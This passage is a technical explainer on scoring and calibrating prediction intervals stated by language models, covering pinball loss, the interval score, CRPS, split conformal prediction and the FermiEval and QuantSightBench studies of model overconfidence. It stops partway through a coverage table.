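# Getting honest uncertainty intervals from language models: quantile losses, interval scores and conformal correction

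## What a prediction interval promises and how it is scored

A prediction interval is a range, given by a lower and an upper bound, that should contain an unknown number with a stated probability. Meteorologists, economists and epidemiologists routinely publish such intervals. Language models can produce them too if a user asks for a range and states how confident the model should be in it. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked language models 1,000 forecasting questions in this way. One question asked for the annual silver supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces. If a model had answered "90 to 150, with 90% confidence", its interval would have contained the actual figure, 117.6.

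The 90% is the interval's nominal level, the probability that the forecaster claims for it. It is written 1 − α, so here α = 0.1 is the claimed chance of a miss. A single question cannot test the claim. Even a deficit of 160 would not have refuted it, because a 90% interval should miss one time in ten. Testing it takes many questions. Coverage is the share of questions on which the true value falls inside the interval, and a forecaster is calibrated when coverage matches the nominal level in the long run. Over shorter runs, coverage varies by chance. On 100 independent questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals will commonly have coverage anywhere from 84% to 96%, and on 1,000 questions from about 88% to 92%.

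Language models' coverage usually falls well below those bands. None of the models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested reached the 90% coverage requested in the prompt. The models were overconfident, meaning that their intervals were too narrow for the stated confidence.

### Why coverage is not enough

A forecaster who knows nothing can still reach 90% coverage by giving an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity on nine questions out of ten and an empty interval on the tenth. These intervals provide no information about the answers. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) call an interval method valid if its coverage is at least 1 − α, and they note that a method that always returns the whole range of possible values meets this definition.

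The same trick can satisfy the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference, a method for data that drift over time. The method widens its intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit, and its long-run error rate provably approaches the target. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that the proof does not depend on the quality of the intervals. It holds even for completely random sets, provided that the method outputs all possible values when its working error rate falls to zero and the empty set when that rate reaches one.

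A less blatant version is to collect the answers to all past questions of a kind, find the range that holds the middle 90% of them, and give that range every time. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to show that a forecast can be calibrated on average but hardly useful, because the range does not depend on the question.

These forecasts lack sharpness, meaning that their intervals are not narrow. The simplest measure of sharpness is average width. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the goal as maximising sharpness subject to calibration, so a narrower interval is better only when coverage holds.

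A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number, and a good one takes account of both qualities. It should be proper, which means that forecasters can get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery illustrate why this matters with 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. The weather model's spread was too small for its errors, so they used different scores to choose a factor by which to multiply it. Four proper scores gave factors between 1.62 and 2.41. An intuitively appealing but improper score, the probability that the forecast had placed within one millibar of the truth, gave 0.02, which would have shrunk the already narrow spread almost to zero.

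### The pinball loss

Proper scores for intervals are based on quantiles. The τ-quantile of a distribution is the value below which a fraction τ of the probability lies. A 90% interval with an equal chance of a miss on each side runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile.

The pinball loss, or quantile loss, grades a guess q at the τ-quantile once the true value y is known:

ρ(y, q) = max( τ(y − q), (τ − 1)(y − q) )

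With τ = 0.95, the quantile loss penalizes a guess that is too low nineteen times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. For example, a guess of 150 has a loss of 9.5 if the truth is 160 and only 0.5 if the truth is 140. This favors guessing high, but the loss still grows as the guess rises further above the truth.

To find out, let F(q) be the probability that the true value is at most q, and raise q by a tiny step. With probability F(q) the truth lies below the guess, and the step makes the loss grow at the rate 1 − τ. With probability 1 − F(q) the truth lies above, and the step makes the loss shrink at the rate τ. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

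(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The expected loss falls as the guess q rises while F(q) is below τ, and increases once F(q) is above τ. The minimum is therefore where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5, the loss weights guesses that are too high and too low equally, so it is half the absolute error and the best guess is the median.

*Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) starts from the fact that minimising the pinball loss over a sample yields the ordinary sample quantile, and extends the method to linear models, in which the quantile varies with the inputs. To do the same with a neural network, a developer replaces the usual squared error with the pinball loss, and the network learns to output a quantile instead of a mean.

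The derivation holds for an expectation under the true distribution, but training uses a finite set of examples, where a lower pinball loss doesn't always mean better calibration. Chung and colleagues proved that for any quantile model that is perfectly calibrated on average over a finite dataset, another exists with lower pinball loss at every level and worse calibration. In the extreme case, a model that had memorised every answer would place all its quantiles on the truth and have zero loss, but its forecasts would express no uncertainty. In their synthetic experiment, calibration got worse even on test data while the pinball loss on the same data kept falling, and the network settled on distributions narrower than the real noise. Chung and colleagues consider the risk highest for very flexible models, which certainly include language models.

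### The interval score

Two bounds need two pinball losses, and their sum has a convenient form. For a stated interval from l to u at nominal level 1 − α, the interval score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval),

with lower values better. The second term is zero when the interval contains the truth. Gneiting and Raftery trace the rule back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and many papers call it the Winkler score.

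The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball loss of l at level α/2 and the pinball loss of u at level 1 − α/2. If y lies inside the interval, the two losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y). They add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. If y lies above u, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u). They add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus 2/α times the overshoot, y − u. The case where y lies below l is symmetric.

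For the 90% interval from 40 to 60, 2/α = 20. If the truth is 55, the score is 20, the width of the interval. If the truth is 70, the score is 20 + 20 × 10 = 220. Raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 if the truth lies beyond the new bound. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the truth has more than a 5% chance of being above the bound. If the forecaster thinks the answer is either 55 or 70, an upper bound of 60 gives an expected score of 20 plus 200 times the probability of 70, while an upper bound of 70 gives a score of 30 either way. The two are equal when the probability of 70 is 5%.

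An experiment by Gneiting and Raftery shows how reporting only coverage and average width, without the score, can mislead. They simulated a random process in which the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one, and issued 100,000 forecasts at the 95% level with each of three methods. The first used the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles given the current value, the second gave the same interval every time, and the third used intervals chosen to minimise average width while keeping 95% coverage overall.

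| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last method ranks best on coverage and width. It does so by shrinking its interval to a single point when uncertainty is greatest, because covering those outcomes requires the widest intervals. The interval score penalises those misses according to how far the outcome falls outside the interval, and it ranks the true quantiles first.

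### Equal tails and the shortest interval

The interval score sets a separate condition on each bound. For a 90% interval, the expected score is best when the forecaster believes there is a 5% chance of the outcome falling below the lower bound and a 5% chance of it falling above the upper one. The 90% coverage follows from these two conditions and is not scored directly. A forecaster who instead reports a 90% range with 1% below and 9% above should expect a worse score.

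For lopsided distributions, the interval score can favour a noticeably wider interval. Suppose a waiting time has an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 minutes, so short waits are the most likely but a few are very long. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from about 5 to 300 minutes, while the shortest 90% interval runs from 0 to about 230. The shortest interval has a worse expected score, about 430 against 397, because the true value lands above it twice as often.

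In *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) used the concept of elicitability to examine whether some other rule could reward the shortest interval. A property of a distribution is elicitable if some scoring rule has an expected value that is best only when the forecaster reports that property. Many rules elicit the equal-tailed interval, but the interval score is the only one, up to rescaling, that treats misses above and below alike and doesn't change when every number shifts by the same amount.

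The shortest interval is not elicitable for several broad classes of distributions, as a small example that Brehmer and Gneiting take from earlier work shows. Suppose one forecast spreads 90% of its probability evenly from 0 to 1 and the other 10% evenly from 2 to 5. Its shortest 90% interval is [0, 1]. A second forecast spreads its 90% evenly from 0 to 2 and is otherwise the same, so its shortest 90% interval is [0, 2]. Any blend of the two also has the shortest interval [0, 2], because [0, 1] holds less than 90% of the blend's probability. A suitable scoring rule would have to give [0, 1] the better expected score under the first forecast and [0, 2] the better one under the second. Expected scores change linearly as the blend shifts from the first forecast to the second, so the two intervals would tie at some blend. No suitable rule can allow that tie, because [0, 2] is the only correct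 answer for every blend and must score strictly better.

The proof for continuous distributions needs stretches of zero probability on either side of the interval. Brehmer and Gneiting left open whether a scoring rule exists for distributions whose density is positive everywhere, including mixtures of normal distributions. They recommend asking for intervals with equal tails, since there is no obvious way to make forecasters report their true shortest interval.

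On questions about small counts, coverage above the nominal level is not necessarily a fault. For a count that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, Brehmer and Gneiting list four correct equal-tailed 80% intervals, from [1, 2] to [0, 3]. Their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%, but all four have the same expected interval score of 3.

### Quantities of different size

The interval score is in the units of the question, so an average over questions about millions of ounces, percentages and national populations reflects little except the populations. Qin and Andriushchenko use questions whose answers range from below 1 to above 100,000, so they take the logarithm of both bounds and of the truth before scoring. The width becomes log(u/l), and the penalty for a miss depends on the ratio between the truth and the nearer bound. The interval from 40 to 60 with a truth of 70 then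 scores 0.41 + 20 × 0.154, or about 3.49, and an interval from 40 million to 60 million with a truth of 70 million gets the same score.

Taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring keeps the score proper. The logarithm preserves order, so the 5% quantile of log Y is the logarithm of the 5% quantile of Y, and honest bounds remain honest when converted from one scale to the other. The shortest interval lacks this property, which is another reason to prefer equal tails. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, warn that taking the logarithm of the finished score instead gives an improper rule, and overconfident models scored best under it in their simulation. Dividing the finished score by the true value can have the same effect.

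The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so the common remedy is to add a small constant a to every value before taking logarithms. By a rule of thumb from Bosse and colleagues, the constant has little effect on values above 5a and almost none above 50a. For small values it affects how forecasters rank, and an interval whose lower bound reaches zero can be extremely wide on the logarithmic scale.

Whether relative error is the right measure depends on the use. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, object to relative measures for epidemics. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, and should be penalized more. This seems right for a public health office. But in a benchmark that mixes questions about silver with questions about aircraft accidents, absolute errors aren't comparable,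 so a logarithmic scale is more sensible.

### Scoring a whole distribution

An interval records two quantiles, and a forecaster may have a view on all of them. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades an entire predictive distribution against one outcome. It is twice the pinball loss, integrated over every level τ from 0 to 1:

CRPS = 2 ∫ ρ(y, q(τ)) dτ,

where q(τ) is the forecast's τ-quantile. Each level contributes a proper score, so the total is proper too. The same number has another form that is much easier to compute from samples:

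CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the truth. The second gives credit for the distance between the draws themselves.

The two forms of the CRPS agree in a small example. Suppose the forecast is 40 or 60 with equal probability and the true value is 70. The draws are off by 30 or 10, which averages 20. Two independent draws differ by 20 half of the time, so E|X − X′| is 10. Subtracting half of that from 20 gives a CRPS of 15. In the quantile form, the forecast quantile is 40 for levels below one half and 60 for levels above. The integral of the quantile loss over each half is 3.75, and twice their sum is also 15. A single forecast of 50 would have scored 20, because the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error.

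Without the credit for spread, the score would be the average distance from the truth, and forecasters would minimise it by putting all their probability on the median, however unsure they were. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same failure for squared distance, where the best strategy is to put all the probability on the mean.

The weighted interval score evaluates forecasts that give several intervals rather than a single interval or a full distribution. The American hub for COVID-19 forecasts adopted it. Teams reported a median and eleven intervals, at levels from 10% to 98%, and the score averages the absolute error of the median with the eleven interval scores, each weighted by α/2. Bracher and colleagues show that with many evenly spaced levels this average approaches the CRPS. The intervals should nest, because a 95% interval that leaves out part of the 90% interval makes no sense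 as a statement of confidence.

All these scores measure distance, so they penalize some kinds of overconfidence fairly mildly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31; the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The second gets the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are closer to the true value. The first gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability assigned to the value that occurred, because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. In a comparison of 26 influenza models, two whose forecasts were too sharp did relatively well on the distance-based scores and exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score. A good average interval score therefore doesn't prove good coverage, and a careful study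 will report both.

### Two senses of "honest"

An interval can be honest in two senses. Its bounds can match the forecaster's own predictive distribution, so a 90% interval runs from that distribution's 5% quantile to its 95% quantile. Its stated coverage can also be correct, so 90% intervals contain the true answer on 90% of questions. Proper scoring rules directly encourage the first kind of honesty. They encourage the second only because a forecaster with better beliefs can expect a better score.

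An interval can match the forecaster's distribution without containing the truth at the stated rate, and vice versa. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for every question puts 5% below 40 and 5% above 60. It gives [40, 60] as its 90% interval each time, but the truth falls inside on only 60% of the questions. The intervals accurately report the distribution, but the forecaster is badly overconfident. If an engineer widens every interval to [30, 70] and these contain the truth 90% of the time, the intervals have the stated coverage but no longer describe the forecaster's distribution. Split conformal prediction makes this kind of adjustment systematically, using the errors on held-out questions.

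Under the second sense, a 90% rate over a whole set of questions could mean 99% on the easy ones and 50% on the hard ones. Chung and colleagues call this average calibration and distinguish it from individual calibration, where the forecast quantiles are correct for every input. They add that finite data are normally not enough to verify individual calibration without further assumptions.

For a language model, even the first sense is ambiguous, because the model's "own distribution" can mean several things. A stated interval is the pair of bounds that the model writes in its answer. One can also compute a range from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next pieces of text, measure the sample spread (the variation among its numeric answers when it is asked the same question many times), or try to estimate a distribution from its internal states. These need not agree. Epstein,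 Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that 90% intervals stated by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, contained the truth on 63% of estimation questions, while 90% sets built from the model's probabilities for the possible answers contained it on 85%. This suggests that 22 points of the 27-point shortfall arose because the stated intervals did not match the model's distribution, and the other five because the distribution did not match the world. The evidence is only suggestive, because the probabilities came from a differently worded request, for a single whole number. The computed ranges also had a worse interval score than the stated ones at this level, so the extra coverage did not make up for the added width.

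### How a language model is trained

Training is one possible source of a gap between a model's distribution and what it states. A base model learns only to predict the next piece of text over a very large collection of documents. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the text that came next. This is the logarithmic score, a strictly proper rule, so this stage favours honest probabilities, though they are probabilities about text rather than about silver. Instruction tuning continues the training on example requests and good replies, so that the model answers a question where a base model might continue with more questions. Preference tuning then moves the model towards replies that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons of replies and train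 the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. If raters prefer confident, narrow ranges, either method will favour narrow ranges, whatever their coverage. Many developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They sample several complete answers, called rollouts, from the model for the same task, a program assigns each a reward, and the update makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward can be a plain mark for right or wrong, but when the task is to state an interval, it can be the interval score with its sign reversed.

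## Order-of-magnitude estimates: the FermiEval study

A Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, asks for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. In October 2025, Epstein and colleagues turned a public collection of Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, into FermiEval, a benchmark for the intervals that language models state. The collection records each answer as an exponent of ten, so 13 means 10¹³.

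Epstein and colleagues kept the questions with answers between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, and used 500 for calibration and 500 for testing. The prompt allowed brief reasoning, then asked for two whole numbers, L and U, that made 10^L to 10^U an interval at the requested level, which was 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. A model that was confident enough in a single power of ten was supposed to give it as both bounds.

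Three of the models were small commercial ones: GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic and a Grok model from xAI. (The study's text lists Grok-3-mini, but its results table lists Grok-4-fast.) The other three had open weights: Qwen2.5-32B, a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral, and TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. All six were overconfident. On average, their 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time.

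### Coverage hardly changed with the requested level

GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at the 95% level and 64% at the 99% level. The dip at the 95% level may be noise, since each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points on 500 questions. Noise is a less plausible explanation for coverage barely rising between the 90% and 99% levels. A calibrated forecaster would miss about 50 questions at the 90% level and about 5 at the 99% level, while GPT-4o-mini missed about 185 and 180.

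Many of these misses were large. At the 99% level, the interval score adds a penalty of 200 points for each power of ten by which an interval misses the truth. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 237.57. Unless its intervals were enormously wide, nearly all of that came from penalties, and its misses averaged about three powers of ten, a factor of a thousand.

The questions are hard enough that intervals should be wide. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) asked 15 open models with 3 to 73 billion parameters for single-number answers to the same 500 test questions. Depending on the model, answers had the right order of magnitude on 15% to 46% of the questions and were off by a factor of more than 100 on 17% to 54%.

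Errors in the answer key may explain some of the shortfall. A US penny is 19 millimetres across and Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies to cover the state. The key gives the exponent as 13, so a model that correctly answered [14, 14] would have been marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited another set of Fermi questions, realFP, and flagged 29 of 529 (5.5%) because the models agreed closely with one another but differed from the key by at least 1.5 powers of ten. Errors at that rate would matter a great deal at the 99% level, where a calibrated forecaster should miss only about five questions in 500, but they would explain only a small part of the 180 misses.

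### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, but later studies found the same overconfidence in some much stronger, newer models on other kinds of question. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for population statistics such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus and 9.5% for Claude Haiku. Extra reasoning effort did not significantly change coverage.

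*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, datasets to analyse with code. This is a different skill, because a model can compute an interval from the data instead of judging how much it knows. The 95% intervals for the size of a causal effect still contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval around it was too narrow. On the harder of two exams, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on questions with a right or wrong answer, but its intervals lowered it to fourth overall.

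### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Epstein and colleagues repaired the intervals with split conformal prediction, which needs no access to the model beyond its answers. The first step is to collect the model's intervals on n calibration questions whose true answers are known. Each interval then gets a score,

s = max(L − y, y − U),

where y is the true answer. If the truth lies outside the interval, the score is the distance to the nearer bound. If it lies inside, the score is zero or negative. With a true answer of 13, the interval [11, 12] scores 1 and the interval [10, 15] scores −2.

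The next step is to sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. For every new question, the method lowers the model's lower bound by q and raises its upper bound by q, which gives [L − q, U + q].

Suppose nine calibration questions have scores of −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 9, and the target is 80%. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 4. A new stated interval of [2, 3] becomes [−2, 7]. If the model's intervals had been too wide, q could have been negative, which would have narrowed them.

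With FermiEval's 500 calibration questions and a 99% target, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 495.99, so q is the 496th score, the fifth largest. At a 99.8% target, q is the 500th score, so the worst calibration miss determines the width of every interval. If k is larger than n, no score is large enough and the method returns an infinite interval. A finite interval therefore requires at least 19 calibration questions at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level.

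### Why the coverage guarantee holds

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the standard proof. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Randomly assigning questions from one pool to the two sets ensures this.

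If we rank the new question's score together with the n calibration scores, breaking ties at random, exchangeability makes it equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability that it is among the k lowest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how k was chosen. When it is among the k lowest, at most k − 1 calibration scores rank below it, so it is at most q, the k-th lowest calibration score. Then L − y ≤ q and y − U ≤ q, so y lies between L − q and U + q.

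The proof assumes nothing about how the model produced its bounds, so the guarantee holds even for a badly overconfident model. For FermiEval's 99% intervals, the guaranteed probability is 496/501, or just over 99%. When no two scores are equal, coverage can't exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1). FermiEval's scores are whole numbers, so many tie. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) shows that ties don't affect the lower limit on coverage but can push coverage further above the target.

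The guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration and test questions, so coverage on any one test set will differ somewhat. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of this coverage. Without ties and with FermiEval's numbers, coverage on the test set should fall between 98.0% and 99.8% about nine times out of ten.

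### What the adjustment achieved

After the adjustment, all three commercial models had close to the requested coverage at every level, and the interval score improved. The table gives each model's average score before and after.

| Level | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Grok | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30.96 → 21.57 | 27.92 → 20.78 | 28.93 → 23.32 | 25.2% |
| 95% | 63.73 → 43.62 | 55.58 → 42.68 | 59.25 → 42.57 | 27.8% |
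| 99% | 321.91 → 122.24 | 237.57 → 108.98 | 318.56 → 125.31 | 59.4% |

Epstein and colleagues give the reduction as 54% in the abstract, which matches the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% confidence level. The reductions grow with the level largely because the penalty for a miss is ten times as large at 99% as at 90%, while the stated intervals miss about equally often.

An adjusted score of 108.98 is still very high for a question about powers of ten. If exactly 1% of the adjusted intervals missed, the score equals the average width plus 200 × 0.01 = 2 times the average distance between the missed answers and their intervals. For the score to reach 109, at least one of those two averages must exceed 36 powers of ten. Either the typical 99% interval was too wide to be informative, or a few answers lay extremely far outside their intervals, or both.

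This happens because the method adds the same q to every interval. At the 99% level, q is determined by a few calibration questions that the model missed by dozens of powers of ten, but it also widens the interval for a question about the force on a tennis ball. If q were 25, a sensible estimate of 100 to 1,000 newtons would become 10⁻²³ to 10²⁸. The great majority of the answers lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰, so a forecaster could give that range every time without reading the question. Epstein and colleagues don't compare their adjusted intervals with such a fixed range, so it is unclear how much the 99% intervals still reflect what the model knows. The problem is much smaller at 90%, where the adjusted scores of 21 to 23 limit the average width to about that many powers of ten.

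One remedy is to widen each interval in proportion to its stated width, which preserves the intervals' relative widths. Hobor and colleagues did this for their population statistics. They divided each estimate's error by the width of its stated interval, took the conformal quantile of these ratios, and made each new interval extend that multiple of the stated width on each side of the estimate. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The multiples were typically between 2 and 5. Because the multiple applies on both sides, the new intervals were typically 4 to 10 times as wide as the stated ones, rather than two to five times as Hobor and colleagues describe.

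The FermiEval study's advice to collect at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject is also too lenient for a 95% target, because k is 16 and 15 questions give only 15 scores. The study's own groups had at most 30 calibration questions, for which k is 30, so the largest error in the group set the width.

### Intervals from token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also tried a method that, unlike conformal prediction, does not need questions with known answers. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next tokens, the short pieces of text from which it builds an answer. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer with only a whole number (the exponent), took the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, and rescaled those of the whole numbers to add up to one. To build a 90% set, they added exponents, most probable first, until their total probability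 exceeded 90%. If the model gives 13 a probability of 50%, 12 a probability of 30% and 14 a probability of 15%, the set is {12, 13, 14} and the interval runs from 12 to 14. They could not test the other two commercial models this way because the providers did not reveal enough of the probabilities.

These ranges had coverage of 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, far above that of the stated intervals. Their interval score was better than that of the stated intervals at 95% (52.70 against 55.58) and 99% (191.03 against 237.57), but worse at 90% (33.32 against 27.92). It was much worse than the conformal score at every level.

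These intervals have no coverage guarantee, and they depend on the prompt and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At the 99% level, they still missed the true answer ten times as often as they should. The cut-off at 20 tokens may be partly responsible, because it removes unlikely answers that such a high-level interval needs to include. To adjust for overconfidence, Epstein and colleagues also flattened or sharpened the probabilities by a single factor, chosen to give the best interval score on the training questions. Like conformal prediction, this version needs questions with known answers, so it loses much of its advantage over that method.

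### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain why coverage stays flat as the requested level rises. Let F be the full distribution that the model's knowledge implies for an answer. They hypothesize that each reply draws on only a slice of F, which holds a fraction β of the total probability, and that the model treats this slice as the whole distribution. The slice starts at a random point, so one reply may lean towards low values and the next towards high ones.

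The coverage that this implies is easy to work out. If a slice starts at level I of F, it ends at level I + β. The model's lower bound is the α/2-quantile of the slice, which lies at level I + αβ/2 of F. Its upper bound lies at level I + β − αβ/2. The probability between them under F is

(I + β − αβ/2) − (I + αβ/2) = (1 − α)β.

If F is correct, the interval covers the truth with probability (1 − α)β, whatever the starting point. As the requested confidence level approaches 100%, coverage therefore approaches only β, the pattern Epstein and colleagues set out to explain.

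For GPT-4o-mini, a β of 0.65 fits about as well as any value.

| Requested level | Observed coverage | Coverage predicted with β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.585 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.618 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.644 |

The agreement is good at 99% but only fair at the other two levels, and it supports the tunnel hypothesis only weakly because a much simpler account fits better. If GPT-4o-mini gave much the same interval whatever level was requested, coverage would be constant, and a constant 0.62 is closer to the three observations overall. The interval scores also fit this account. The penalty for a miss doubles between the 90% and 95% levels, so the score should roughly double if the intervals were narrow and hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 27.92 to 55.58, almost exactly double. Asking for 50% intervals would separate the two accounts, but FermiEval tested no level below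 90%. At 50%, the tunnel hypothesis predicts coverage of 0.325, while the simpler account predicts about 0.62.

Epstein and colleagues also suggest a mechanism for the overconfidence. When a model reasons before answering, it follows one chain of assumptions, and its answer reflects only the uncertainty within that chain. If so, averaging over many chains would restore the missing spread. Later results from Hobor and colleagues give this idea little support. Two models that did no extended reasoning were about as overconfident as the others, and when the reasoning models used more reasoning effort, their intervals became somewhat wider relative to the estimate.

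### The proposed remedy

If the tunnel hypothesis is right, a user can recover the full distribution by asking the same question many times. For a 90% interval, the user takes the 5% quantile of the stated lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the stated upper bounds.

With β = 0.65, the stated lower bounds lie at levels of F spread evenly between 0.0325 and 0.3825. The point 5% of the way along that range is 0.0325 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.05, the level an honest lower bound should have. The same calculation puts the upper bound at 0.95. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any β, so the user doesn't need to know how narrow the tunnel is.

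Epstein and colleagues report no experiment with this remedy, which would also require many replies at high confidence levels. A 99% interval needs the 0.5% quantile of the lower bounds, and only one in 200 replies is expected to fall below that point. Epstein and colleagues did describe a related procedure, which builds intervals from many answers sampled at a tuned temperature, but they left it out of the experiments because it required too much sampling.

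The remedy works only if the stated bounds vary between replies as much as the hypothesis implies. Fortuna and Bertalanič's data on single estimates suggest that they may not. On realFP, the middle half of five answers to the same question typically spanned 0.21 powers of ten, while the median error was 1.86. Under the hypothesis, with β = 0.65, a bell-shaped F and estimates at the centre of their slices, the middle half should span about 1.2. The experiment used a low temperature of 0.4, which reduces variation. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it to 1.0 for four of the models, the span reached only 0.44, about half of what the hypothesis predicts for those four. If stated bounds vary as little as these estimates, the interval between their outer quantiles will be barely wider than a single stated interval.

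### Whether the full belief is right

Both the coverage formula and the claimed benefit of the remedy assume that F is correct, meaning that true answers fall in its lowest 5% on 5% of questions, and likewise for other percentages. The theorem guarantees only that the outer quantiles converge to those of F. If F is too narrow or in the wrong place, the intervals can match F and still miss the true answer too often.

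The errors on the FermiEval test questions suggest, but do not prove, that the models' beliefs are wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that for the median model, about 89% of the variation in error was common to all of a model's answers to the same question. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1%. But a forecaster with a wide, perfectly calibrated distribution would also give much the same central estimate every time, and so would be wrong by much the same amount. To judge the belief, we have to check whether the distribution is wide enough to allow for the error.

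Other results are more direct evidence that F, the model's belief, is itself wrong. If a model's beliefs were correct, its errors would average close to zero over hundreds of questions, but on realFP the average error was clearly different from zero for 10 of the 15 models. Fortuna and Bertalanič also fitted a straight line that predicts the true power of ten from a model's estimate. The slope would be one if the beliefs were correct, but it was lower, which means that the models' most extreme estimates were too extreme. GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, which Epstein and colleagues treat as a direct measure of its belief, gave 99% ranges that contained the true answer only 90% of the time. Conformal prediction compares the stated bounds with true answers, so it corrects for a mistaken belief as well as for a narrow view of it.

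## Forecasting real quantities: the QuantSightBench study

FermiEval's questions are about quantities that someone could already look up or work out. A forecast is about a number nobody knows yet, so its interval has to allow for future events as well as gaps in the model's knowledge. Qin and Andriushchenko built QuantSightBench to measure whether language models' intervals are wide enough for both, and published their results in April 2026.

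An automated pipeline drafted the questions from news articles. Qin and Andriushchenko kept those that had a numerical answer and depended on an uncertain outcome, with resolution dates from September 2025 to January 2026. About a quarter of the 1,000 questions concern business, finance and technology, and nearly a fifth concern politics. The rest cover other topics, including transport and sport. The study tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the developers of GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. All had documented training cutoffs before September 2025.

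Each model answered in three settings: with only the question, with the question and background information, and with unlimited searches of a fixed collection of about 320,000 news articles. The main results come from the search setting. Its prompt called for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at the 90% level, and included an instruction to rely on prior knowledge "with wide intervals" if the model found nothing relevant.

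### How far coverage fell short

The table gives the coverage of eight of the eleven models, none of which reached 90%. Its last column is a rough estimate, calculated from coverage, of how many times wider a model's intervals would have to be to reach 90%. The estimate assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the intervals are too narrow by the same proportion on every question.

| Model | Coverage | Width needed, as a multiple of the stated width |
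|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 |
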